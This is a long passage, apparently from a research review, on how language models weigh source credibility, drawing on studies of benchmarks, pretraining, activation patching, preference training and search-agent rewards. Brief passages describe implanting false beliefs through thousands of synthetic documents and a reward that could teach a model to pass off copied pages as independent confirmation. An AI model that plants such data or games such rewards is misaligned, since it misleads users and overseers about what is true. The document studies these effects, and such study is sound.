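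In one task, the model was asked a factual question and shown irrelevant pages along with a single untrustworthy document that answered it. The model was supposed to reply that it didn't know. In another, a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one gave different answers, and the model had to give the trustworthy document's answer. In the last task, the model wrote a factual summary from a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one, each containing a fact that the other lacked. Using the untrustworthy document's fact counted as an error. The table gives error rates for the unattributed documents, with *Britannica* as the trustworthy source.

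| Model | Poor document alone | Contradicted by *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 83% | 14% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

When *Britannica* contradicted a poor document, OpenAI's o3 followed *Britannica* about 98% of the time, but when nothing contradicted the same kind of document, o3 repeated its claims every time. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models can recognise differences in quality but have trouble not copying the text they are given. Models that reason before answering were much better at resolving contradictions, while larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

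If the models in the first task had been forced to guess the unknown agency's budget, they should have guessed the only figure available, since by the odds rule even a weak report can be better than none. But the prompt let them say that they didn't know, and a user who receives only the figure can't tell that it came from an anonymous rant.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can identify an unreliable source and still use it. Given a *Wikipedia*-style article and a piece of fan fiction about the same agency, it began its reasoning by writing that fan fiction is not a factual source and needs caution. It then drafted a sentence about grants for local projects, which only the fan fiction had mentioned, and its final summary named the fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Ahdritz and Kleiman report that this kind of failure was common, and that in these cases the model gradually stopped following its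 own warning as its reasoning went on. They think better instruction-following over long inputs might help.

The synthetic documents probably made the test easier. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites about the same events, and inserted a conflicting detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the synthetic documents to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9% to 24%. The real articles resembled each other in style, which may have removed a useful clue. Some of Gemini's errors were refusals to answer. When asked to explain these refusals, it typically responded that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but that it couldn't answer because the articles disagreed.

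*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar gap for the quality of evidence. In over a million trials, six models from four families reliably spotted made-up statistics when they examined each one on its own, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. They endorsed the source even when they had flagged the fabrication in their reasoning.

Learn2Discern includes models only up to GPT-5, and the SMeL Test only up to the first half of 2025, so neither shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 do. Better reasoning may have reduced the errors on contradictions, but it is less clear that it would help with source discernment, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. Song and colleagues tested newer agents in live searches and found that they often passed over a better result on a site they avoided, but the experiment measured how well results met a request, not whether they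 were true.

### Whose ratings count as the truth

Nearly all the evidence about news sites depends on expert ratings, and people disagree about those ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of American outlets with a YouGov survey of public trust. The ratings correlated with the trust reported by Democrats (0.72) and Independents (0.77). The correlation for Republicans was negative (−0.47) but not statistically significant. In Germany, the experts' ratings correlated strongly with the views of people who agreed with mainstream media (0.86) but not with the views of those who rejected it (−0.08).

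The experts may still be right despite this disagreement, since trust in an outlet and the accuracy of its reporting are different things. But the disagreement affects how to interpret claims of political bias in models. Yang and Menczer found that seven of their nine models rated left-leaning American sites higher, relative to the experts' ratings, than right-leaning ones. If the experts were too harsh on one side, the measured bias would be wrong by the same amount. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning partly because they agree with experts, whose ratings are closer to the views of the left.

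Models may also have read the ratings during training, in which case close agreement with them could reflect memory rather than judgement. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B named a media-rating organisation in 1.8% of its explanations. Mixtral's ratings of American outlets had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, but only 0.08 with Independents' ratings on YouGov's scale, although Independents and experts largely agreed. A single ordering of the outlets could not produce all of these figures, so Mixtral probably ordered them differently on the two scales. This suggests that it was partly recalling published ratings, though sensitivity to the wording could have the same effect.

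Coverage is another weakness of the ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check developed its political scale for the United States, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that it may fit German parties poorly. *Brand-as-Memory* calls its ratings "contested and Anglophone-centric", and treats a model's agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. Even a fair rating of a whole site hides differences between subjects. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, but nobody has rated thousands of sites by subject.

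Researchers can avoid the dispute by inventing the sources. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a generator that builds artificial webs, with thousands of articles on news sites, blogs and conspiracy sites. The designers set each site's credibility and keep it unrelated to how often the site publishes, so a model can't succeed by trusting the most prolific one. Such a test has an undisputed right answer, but it only shows how well a model uses the clues in the pages, not whether it judges real outlets such as Reuters correctly.

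The dispute matters less for the central finding than for the claims about political bias. Errors in the expert scores would push source discernment towards zero, but they can't explain why models depart from their own ratings. Nor can they explain why models repeat fan fiction as fact, since people of any political view would consider it a poor source on a government budget.

### When a famous name is a reasonable guide

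Relying on well-known sources makes sense if they are more often reliable and the agent has no better information about the site. Suppose reliable outlets are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, and that 80% of well-known outlets are reliable but only half of obscure ones. A report from a well-known outlet will then be right 84% of the time, and one from an obscure outlet 75%. On a yes or no question that starts at even odds, the first report moves the odds to about 5 to 1 and the second to 3 to 1, so the agent should favour the well-known outlet, but only moderately.

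An agent should ignore an outlet's fame once it knows whether the outlet is reliable. If it learns that the famous outlet is unreliable, the chance that the outlet's report is right falls to 60%, however many readers it has. The agent should then strongly prefer an obscure outlet that it knows to be reliable. In Learn2Discern, each level of popularity included equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites, so popularity didn't help to identify the reliable ones. A model that knew nothing about the individual sites couldn't have known this, and its small preference for popular ones may have been a sensible guess. But the models did have some idea of which sites were reliable, and they were wrong to give it so little weight.

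The shortcut is also useless when no well-known source has covered the question. This can happen in a data void, a topic with so little web content that a few pages can determine the answer. Yang and Menczer warn that people searching for misinformation topics are especially likely to find unfamiliar sites, the kind that larger models most often leave unrated. An agent that must answer anyway has to judge the page by its contents or repeat whatever it finds.

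## What pretraining teaches a model about sources

Language models can rate thousands of news sites from their web addresses, and their ratings agree moderately well with those of experts. Some models' training data may include published ratings, but these cover few of the places where people post claims, so much of what a model has learned about sources probably comes from ordinary text in its pretraining data.

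### Why prediction could reward attention to sources

During pretraining, a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and what it learns from one document can help it predict others. If an encyclopedia gives the year a bridge opened, a model that learns the date will better predict travel guides, school quizzes and the engineer's obituary. Learning a wrong date from a forum joke will make those predictions worse. Training may therefore favour weights that make the model learn more from encyclopedias than from jokes, provided the text contains something that distinguishes the two.

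Prediction rewards agreement with other text, whether or not that text is true. A source that repeats a popular misconception also helps a model predict the many other pages that repeat it. If hundreds of sites copy one press release, its publisher will look dependable to the model even if nobody checked the claim.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining leaves a model with a preference for certain kinds of text. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting life stories for each, for example one in the style of a newspaper and one in the style of a novel. They then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on both and checked which version's facts it rated as more probable. A model with no preference would favor each style 50% of the time. This one favored newspaper style over novels 64% of the time and over social media posts 61%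 of the time, but over scientific reports only 50% of the time. It favored correct spelling over poor spelling 60% of the time. Since the people were fictional, the model had no other facts about them, so the preference must have come from its earlier training.

Agreement among documents may explain how such preferences arise. Li and colleagues opened some biographies of fictional people with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of these people, they added unattributed biographies that mostly matched the first group's version. For the rest, the model saw one version from each group and no unattributed biographies, but it still tended to favour the first group's version. When the added biographies matched each group's version equally often, the model showed almost no preference. The same method could erase the model's existing preference for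 newspaper style over novels, and even reverse it when nine out of ten added biographies matched the novels' version.

These experiments used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small collection of text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to repeat the test in pretraining.

### Learning more from a tag with a good record

A source's good record might also affect how much a model later learns from it. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by training a model on the source's record in one stage and on its new claims in another. By "implicit meta-learning" they mean a change in how a model learns that arises from ordinary training, without anyone designing it.

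They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Separate documents, called definitions, each contained a tag, an alias and the real name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags represented sources and were also random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

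In the first stage, definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers. If such a definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag never matched, so an alias defined as Socrates had answers that were false of Socrates. The model could answer the questions better by learning the definitions with the reliable tag.

The second stage introduced new aliases for new people, with definitions but no questions. All the definitions were correct, and only the tags differed. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently,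 and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

The control conditions help rule out other explanations. Some aliases had questions but no definitions, which showed how much the model could work out from the other answers about a person. Others never appeared in training, which showed how often it could guess correctly, for example about someone's gender. The researchers also varied the tags' reliability. When both tags were right half the time, the tag made no difference. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. The training questions contradicted those false definitions, so a source's record could outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim.

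The researchers also gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unseen tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined both stages into one. On that question, the two-stage experiment shows that the model learns less from a source with a bad record than from one with a good record, but it doesn't show that a good record gives a source an advantage over an unfamiliar one.

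Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the basic effect in several other language models, in a tiny one trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at about 1 billion weights and grew with size. It may have grown partly because larger models store more general knowledge. Learning that an alias refers to Socrates helps a model little if it has stored few facts about him.

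### How a tag could change learning

The explanation that the researchers favour concerns gradients. The gradient for a piece of text gives the direction in which to change the weights so as to improve the prediction of that text fastest. If the gradients for two texts point the same way, learning one also improves the prediction of the other. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

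*alignment = average cosine similarity between the gradient for a definition and the gradients for the questions and answers about the same alias*

After first-stage training, alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, measured on aliases that the model had not yet seen. A training step on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" would therefore also have moved the model towards answering that xyz was a queen. A step on a definition with the unreliable tag would have had less effect on such answers.

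The first stage could produce this difference because aligning a false definition with its questions would make the model's answers worse. The usual practice of training in small batches of documents may be a more general cause. Earlier theoretical work suggests that it steers a model towards weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. This tendency should weaken as batches grow. The effect of the tags did weaken with larger batches, and it almost disappeared when a single batch held nearly all the data. But the models trained on large batches also did worse overall, so the result is not decisive.

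In the main experiment, the model probably did not store each definition with its tag and check the tag when it answered a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the tag that had introduced the alias from the model's internal activity while it answered. The classifier failed for definitions in the standard word order, although it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The tag's record seems to have affected how the model learned a claim, and the model may not have kept any usable information about where the claim came from.

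### What web addresses add

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold by training models from scratch on synthetic biographies. A model trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per weight, so a model with 100 million weights would store about 100 million bits. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, or to about 5 million bits in this example. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two, or about 50 million bits remaining, without any explanation of what the token meant. A web address could serve the same purpose in real training data.

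Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the head of each paragraph. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a document counted as useful because its facts came up often in training, not because other documents confirmed them. The experiment shows that a model can use a label to find text worth memorising, but not that it can use one to find true text.

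In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's real domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights reached the same average score on ten tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion, which is 33% fewer tokens. Models with 600 million to 8 billion weights also improved, though the researchers ran each experiment only once.

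An address in the prompt also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 61% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54% with that of the message board 4chan, and 55% with no address. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, helped on such tasks too, so an address's wording alone can influence a model. During training, however, the wording mattered little. Gao and colleagues ran experiments that replaced addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that the main role of addresses in training is to group documents from the same source. This fits the idea that a model learns what a site is like from the site's own pages.

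Follow-up studies reached different conclusions about whether other labels work as well. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that full web addresses sped up the training of a 1.5-billion-weight model, but that topic labels and scores for educational quality did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same set-up with more detailed labels and found that these helped. The first study rounded its quality scores to whole numbers, which left only three levels, while the second used two-digit scores. The table shows their results, with scores averaged over nine tests.

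| Label before each document | Tokens needed to match ordinary training on 100 billion | Score after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 60 billion | 47.7 |
| Detailed quality score | 60 billion | 47.3 |
| Detailed topic and format | 80 billion | 47.3 |
| Rounded quality score | No saving | 46.6 |
| Broad topic and format | No saving | 46.7 |

The savings of up to 40% correspond to a gain of at most one point in the final score. In the earlier study, addresses helped only when the prompt included five worked examples, and Gao and colleagues' method brought no improvement, perhaps because the data and tests were different. A model trained with both addresses and detailed quality scores learned faster at first but ended up no better than one trained without labels.

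The domain name alone gave about half the gain of the full address, raising the score to 47.2. The rest of an address often summarises the page, which helps a model predict the text but has little to do with who published it. Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence that addresses teach a model about quality. They trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality score from a model's internal state, and these were more accurate for models trained with addresses. However, the score measured educational value rather than factual accuracy.

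It is unclear how much of this applies to the assistants that people use. Web crawls record the address of every page, but according to Fan and colleagues, developers usually discard it before pretraining, along with the author and date. A model trained this way has to learn about Reuters from bylines, links, quotations and other people's remarks about it. It may also infer quality from the writing. In *Beyond URLs*, a model was trained with the same five blank tokens before every document, and its attention to them came to vary with the document's quality.

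### When credible-looking documents teach no more

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found no sign that a model absorbs a false claim more deeply when respected institutions appear to make it. We would expect that effect if models learned more from reputable sources. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a single false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then tested how deeply the model had absorbed the claim, for instance by asking it for smart-oven code or arguing against the claim over several turns.

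To test the effect of credibility, the researchers had Claude edit the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, attribute them to believable fictional ones, or remove every affiliation. All three versions were equally effective at instilling the belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but this edit also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. In a separate comparison, the model's belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. This suggests that people who plant text for models to learn from may gain little by adding a borrowed name to a large, consistent set of documents.

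The result contradicts the experiment with tags less directly than it seems to, because all 40,000 documents agreed and the model never had to choose between a reputable source and a disreputable one. By the odds rule, 40 independent reports from sources that are right only 60% of the time would multiply the odds of a claim by about 11 million. With thousands of documents, even an ideal reader who mistook them for independent reports would hardly need to know who wrote them. Slocum and colleagues found that between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough to implant a false claim, so the full set may have been enough almost regardless of the sources' credibility. A better test would use fewer documents, or have reputable and disreputable sources contradict each other.

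Khan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near words of praise. They searched ten widely used pretraining collections for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", the criterion in their news experiments. The counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

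This rules out little more than the simplest form of learning by association. A document may mention Fox News and journalistic standards to accuse the channel of lacking them, yet it adds to a raw count just as praise would. The collections may also differ from the text each tested model was trained on. Counting favourable and unfavourable mentions separately in a model's actual training data would be more informative.

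Experiments provide good evidence that, in models of roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, a source's agreement with other text can change what a model learns from it. It is still an inference that the same holds for the much larger models behind public assistants. The effects grew with size in the Pythia models, which gives the inference some support, but apparent credibility made no difference in the largest model in any of these experiments. To settle the question, someone would have to pretrain a large model twice, changing only how often one outlet's statements agree with the rest of the text. Later training also complicates the inference, because models built on the same pretrained base can end up with different source preferences.

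### Where an outlet's name takes effect inside a model

*Brand-as-Memory* traces where an outlet's learned reputation influences the judgement of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B by changing only the outlet's name on images of news pages. The researchers asked the model whether each page came from a credible news source and measured the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No". It averaged 6.3 for *The New York Times* and −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. Considering only those two answers, these averages correspond to a 99.8% and a 1% probability of "Yes", respectively.

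The model's ranking of the eight outlets closely matched their ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The uncertainty is large because there are so few outlets, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 1. The model also made a clear mistake in rating the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, since Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mirror* higher.

A model of this kind processes its input through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. To find the layers that matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a page headed *Daily Mail*, copied its internal state at one layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the same page headed *National Enquirer*. They then calculated how far the answer moved:

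*transfer = (score after the swap − original* Enquirer *score) ÷ (*Daily Mail *score − original* Enquirer *score)*

A transfer of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a transfer of 1 means it carried over the whole difference between the outlets. Transfer stayed near zero through about the first 60% of the layers, jumped to 0.37 at layer 19, and kept rising. The researchers conclude that the model forms its judgement of credibility in layers 19 to 21 of 28. A simple classifier could tell the high-rated outlets from the low-rated ones at every layer, including the first, but it was probably just recognising their names. Detecting a name inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to judge credibility.

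The researchers found the same relative position in a second model, InternVL3-8B, and take this as a sign that the mechanism is general. But both models build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model, so they are less independent than they appear.

Further tests combined the outlet names with well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same article. The outlet's name affected the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The model could recognise good sourcing, since the outlet had almost no effect on its answer when it was asked directly whether the article cited specific sources. Information about the outlet and the sourcing passed through the same layers about equally well, but the name produced a larger change in the model's internal state.

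The researchers could also weaken the effect of the name by altering that state. They found a direction in it that corresponds to low credibility and shifted the state in that direction when the model read pages from reputable outlets. This reduced those outlets' advantage over disreputable ones by 41% when both carried the poorly sourced article, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The same shift also changed the scores of seven outlets that the researchers had not used to find the direction, though less strongly. The model therefore seems to represent credibility partly on a scale shared by many outlets, and not only as a separate fact about each one.

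These tests show that the finished model uses an outlet's reputation, but not at what stage of training it learned that reputation. The effect varies widely among models of similar size. The score gap between the most and least trusted outlets was 10.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 2.3 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. *Brand-as-Memory* attributes this variation to differences in pretraining data, but the models also differ in their later training, and the experiments did not separate the two.

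## What preference training and written instructions add

After pretraining, a developer trains a model further on example conversations, judgements of which answer is better, or tasks with checkable results, and usually also gives it written instructions. Any of these steps can change which websites the model favours, even if nobody mentions websites.

### Two models built on the same base

Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same pretrained base, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Meta trained one to follow instructions, while DeepSeek trained the other to imitate reasoning written by its larger model R1. The two had markedly different source preferences, and the difference must come from what the developers did after pretraining.

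Another pair of models suggests that the base model matters too. Tulu-3-8B and Meta's version of Llama 3.1 share a base model, but different teams did their later training. In the live searches run by Song and colleagues, the two models' preference scores for 12 common sites differ by about 3 points on average, and by 9 at most. The next most similar model to Meta's version, Qwen2.5-32B, differs from it by 5 points on average.

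Neither comparison isolates the effect of one training method, because the developers used different data as well as different methods. Khan and colleagues say they did not determine what causes the preferences.

### Teaching a model to favour an invented shop

Song and colleagues tested whether preference training can create a source preference. They invented three pairs of shops, with names like Kelto and Varnis, so that the models would have no existing preference among them. They took real products from web searches, removed the names of the real sites, and paired products found for the same request. In each training pair, one product met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the label marked that product as the right choice, regardless of the shop's name.

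Song and colleagues made three versions of the training data, which differed only in how they assigned shop names to products. One shop in each pair had the better product in 80% of the 5,000 product pairs in one version, 50% in another and 20% in the third. Each product pair appeared in both orders, so position didn't indicate which product was better. The researchers used DPO to train three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on each version. The training data showed the models which product to choose without explaining why.

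The test used new requests and pairs of products that met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both shop names and in both positions, so a model whose choices depended only on the products would pick each shop half the time.

| Training pairs in which the shop had the better product | How often the models then picked that shop between equal products |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 50% | 49% to 51% |
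| 20% | 24% to 29% |

A rate of 75% means that, on balance, the name determined about half of the choices, not three quarters. A model that always chose by name would pick the favoured shop 100% of the time, one that never did would pick it 50% of the time, and 75% is halfway between.

### Why the objective allows a shortcut

DPO adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair of answers, the loss is:

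*loss = −ln σ(β × (shift towards the better answer − shift towards the worse answer))*

The shift towards an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Song and colleagues set to 0.1. Before training, both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. The formula does not take into account why the model prefers an answer.

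Suppose a model ignored the products and looked only at the shop's name. If one shop has the better product in 80% of pairs, the model can reduce its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 by favouring that shop. If the shop has the better product in only 20% of pairs, the model can get the same reduction by avoiding it. At 50%, the name doesn't help, because favouring either shop would raise the loss on half the pairs by more than it lowered the loss on the other half.

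The name is useful evidence during training because the models sometimes misjudge products. Checking whether a description satisfies five requirements is harder than recognising one word, so the name helps when a description leaves the model unsure. By the odds rule, an 80% record gives odds of 4 to 1. The model keeps using the name in the test, where neither product is better and so the name predicts nothing.

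The same thing could happen in ordinary preference training. A model that learned from good medical answers to favour government sites could then choose a weak government page over a better one from elsewhere. Song and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which an agent's choices become training data and strengthen the preference that produced them.

The experiment shows that preference training can create a source preference, but it doesn't show that today's assistants acquired theirs this way. The models were small, they chose between only two products, and the link between shop and quality was strong. In live search, sites with better results tended to get higher preference scores, but Song and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish what was in the models' training data.

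### Rebalancing a preference for Amazon

Song and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real shops. Before this training, all three models favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress when the products were equally good. The table shows how often the models picked Amazon over Etsy, depending on how often Amazon had the better product in training.

| Model | Before training | Amazon better in 50% of pairs | Amazon better in 80% | Amazon better in 20% |
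|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 52% | 79% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 52% | 79% | 23% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 63% | 51% | 83% | 18% |

The results for eBay and AliExpress were similar. Balanced data almost removed the preference, and 5,000 pairs were enough to reverse it.

It is less obvious why balanced data should remove a preference that a model already has. The DPO loss measures change from the starting model, so it doesn't reward the model for becoming neutral about Amazon. The training may have made the models respond more strongly to the product descriptions, so that a mild preference for Amazon decided fewer of their choices. If so, the preference might return when the descriptions contain little information.

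For balancing to work, a developer also has to know which site each answer relies on and find enough good answers from the less favoured sites. This is manageable for four shops but much harder for the whole web.

### What human judges reward

When people judge answers, the model also learns from whatever makes an answer look trustworthy to them. OpenAI tried early on to have raters consider sources explicitly in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, quote passages and write answers with references. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Under the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. They did not have to check the facts independently. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference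 backed it or if it was common knowledge.

Training used only the raters' overall verdict, reduced to better, worse or equally good. A rater's doubts about a reference could therefore affect the model only by changing that verdict, which also reflected the rater's judgements of clarity, relevance and completeness. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model, which predicts these verdicts, to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

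Five contractors provided about half of the data, and two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues expected some people to disagree with their rules for rating trustworthiness, and they thought the model had not learned much of the rules' nuance. They also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results to prevent the model from copying answers from them, so it got no practice in judging either site.

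WebGPT gave true answers more often than GPT-3 on a test built around common misconceptions. Nakano and colleagues believe this is because Bing's filtering and their instructions encouraged the model to use reliable sources. But it still sometimes quoted very unreliable ones, and in one case answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence.

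Ordinary users judge citations less carefully. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from two anonymous AI search systems side by side and collected more than 12,000 votes for the better answer. They used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims they were cited for. Users apparently gave an answer almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. The coefficient, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

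The kind of site cited mattered less. Answers did slightly better if they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.07), community platforms such as Substack (0.06) or social media (0.06), and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia (−0.07). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about recent events such as sports results.

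These are correlations, so something else about the answers may explain them. Still, a reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to reward extra citations whether or not they were relevant. The votes would not explain the preferences Song and colleagues found. Their agents avoided Reddit, Facebook and Medium, while these users mildly favoured answers that cited community platforms and social media. But people may want different things from a conversation than from a search for a hotel or a research paper.

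### Rewards for agents that do research

Developers now train many search agents without human judges, using reinforcement learning on questions with short, checkable answers. The agent searches, reads and answers, and receives a reward if its answer is correct. This too could teach the agent a shortcut, because if one site has the answers to most of the training questions, going there first earns more reward.

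A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* gives the example of four agents that all answer "1945". One cites two independent sources, another cites three pages copied from the same source, another ignores a page that disagrees, and the last cites the disagreeing page as support. All four would receive the same reward. Among 256 answers from Tencent's commercial assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check, 85 cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and another 32 failed to mention that the retrieved pages disagreed.

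Some newer rewards take citations into account. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives an agent that answers correctly an additional reward based on how well it grounds its reasoning in evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on the content of the citations, including whether the cited passages support the claims, and 40% on their format. Neither part depends on who published the passage, so an agent would get the same citation reward for a supporting passage from a content farm as for one from a regulator.

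*SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) does include credibility. It trains small language models to choose which agents should handle a query, and part of the reward scores the content that those agents retrieve:

*content reward = α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust*

Trust here means the credibility of the source, and α sets the balance between the two scores, which another language model assigns. The trained model can therefore learn no more about credibility from the reward than the judge's scores reflect, and it may pick up the judge's own source preferences. Models' judgments of news sites match each other more closely than they match experts' judgments, so a second model may not catch the judge's mistakes.

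The Tencent and Peking University researchers behind the audit of Yuanbao trained a reward model to score how an answer uses its evidence. The model checks, in order, whether the main claim has a citation, whether several sources support it, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer identifies any conflict between sources. If there is a conflict, the model also checks whether the answer attributes each claim to its source and whether it weighs the sources' authority and recency. The score, from 1 to 7, depends on how far the answer gets before it fails a check.

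They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of search results, with this score as the only reward. On 512 questions, the average score, as judged by a separate model, rose from 2.8 to 4.2. The share of answers with the top score rose only from 5% to 10%.

The improvement was in how the model used evidence, not in whether its answers were true. It doesn't show that the model learned which sites deserve trust, because each document in the data came with a label for its authority level. The model could learn to use that label, but somebody had to assign it.

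Such a reward can also create a new problem by teaching a model to present copies as independent confirmation. If every page on a question copies one original, no honest answer can score above 3, so a model that scores higher may have learned to do this. The researchers therefore analysed these questions separately.

### What developers put in writing

A developer can also tell an agent directly what makes a source good. Anthropic described doing this in a June 2025 account of its research agents, which Willison quotes. Human testers noticed that the agents favored content farms, so the engineers added "source quality heuristics" (rules of thumb for judging sources) to the prompts. Anthropic reported that this helped resolve the problem.

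This fix did not require retraining, so the model could probably already recognise many of the better sources but gave that knowledge too little weight. The quoted passage doesn't measure the improvement, and other researchers got mixed results from the prompts they tested.

Written principles can also influence a model during training. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* (2026) describes the company's constitution for Claude, a document about the model's intended values and behaviour, as a crucial part of training that directly shapes what Claude does. It adds that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. Training with a principle affects the model's weights, so the principle can still influence an agent whose prompt never mentions it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access models and notes that some models for specialised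 uses don't fully fit it.

Companies appear to have published little about how they train their current assistants to judge sources. If an assistant trusts a regulator over a forum, an outsider usually can't tell whether this comes from pretraining, raters, an automatic reward or a written rule. Researchers could investigate this with open models such as Tulu 3, which is available in versions from successive stages of training. They could measure the revealed ranking at each stage and compare the changes with how often the preferred answers in the training data relied on each site.

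## What the search system decides before the model reads

An agent's search system judges websites first, and the model then applies its own preferences to the pages that the search returns. For *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent 651 questions to a small OpenAI model with web search and recorded the results of every search. All 22,315 web addresses that the model cited had appeared in those results.

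### What each stage selects for

Selection begins with the wording of the query. In the same tests, one search call sent about four queries and returned a single re-ranked list of their pooled results. Small changes in wording can alter the results considerably. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. They compared the results using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists and gives more weight to agreement near the top. For Google's AI Overviews, two runs of an unchanged query scored 0.69, while an original query and its edited version scored 0.49. Google's ordinary results varied less, scoring 0.86 and 0.74 on the same comparisons. Models often make much larger changes than these when they rewrite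 a user's question.

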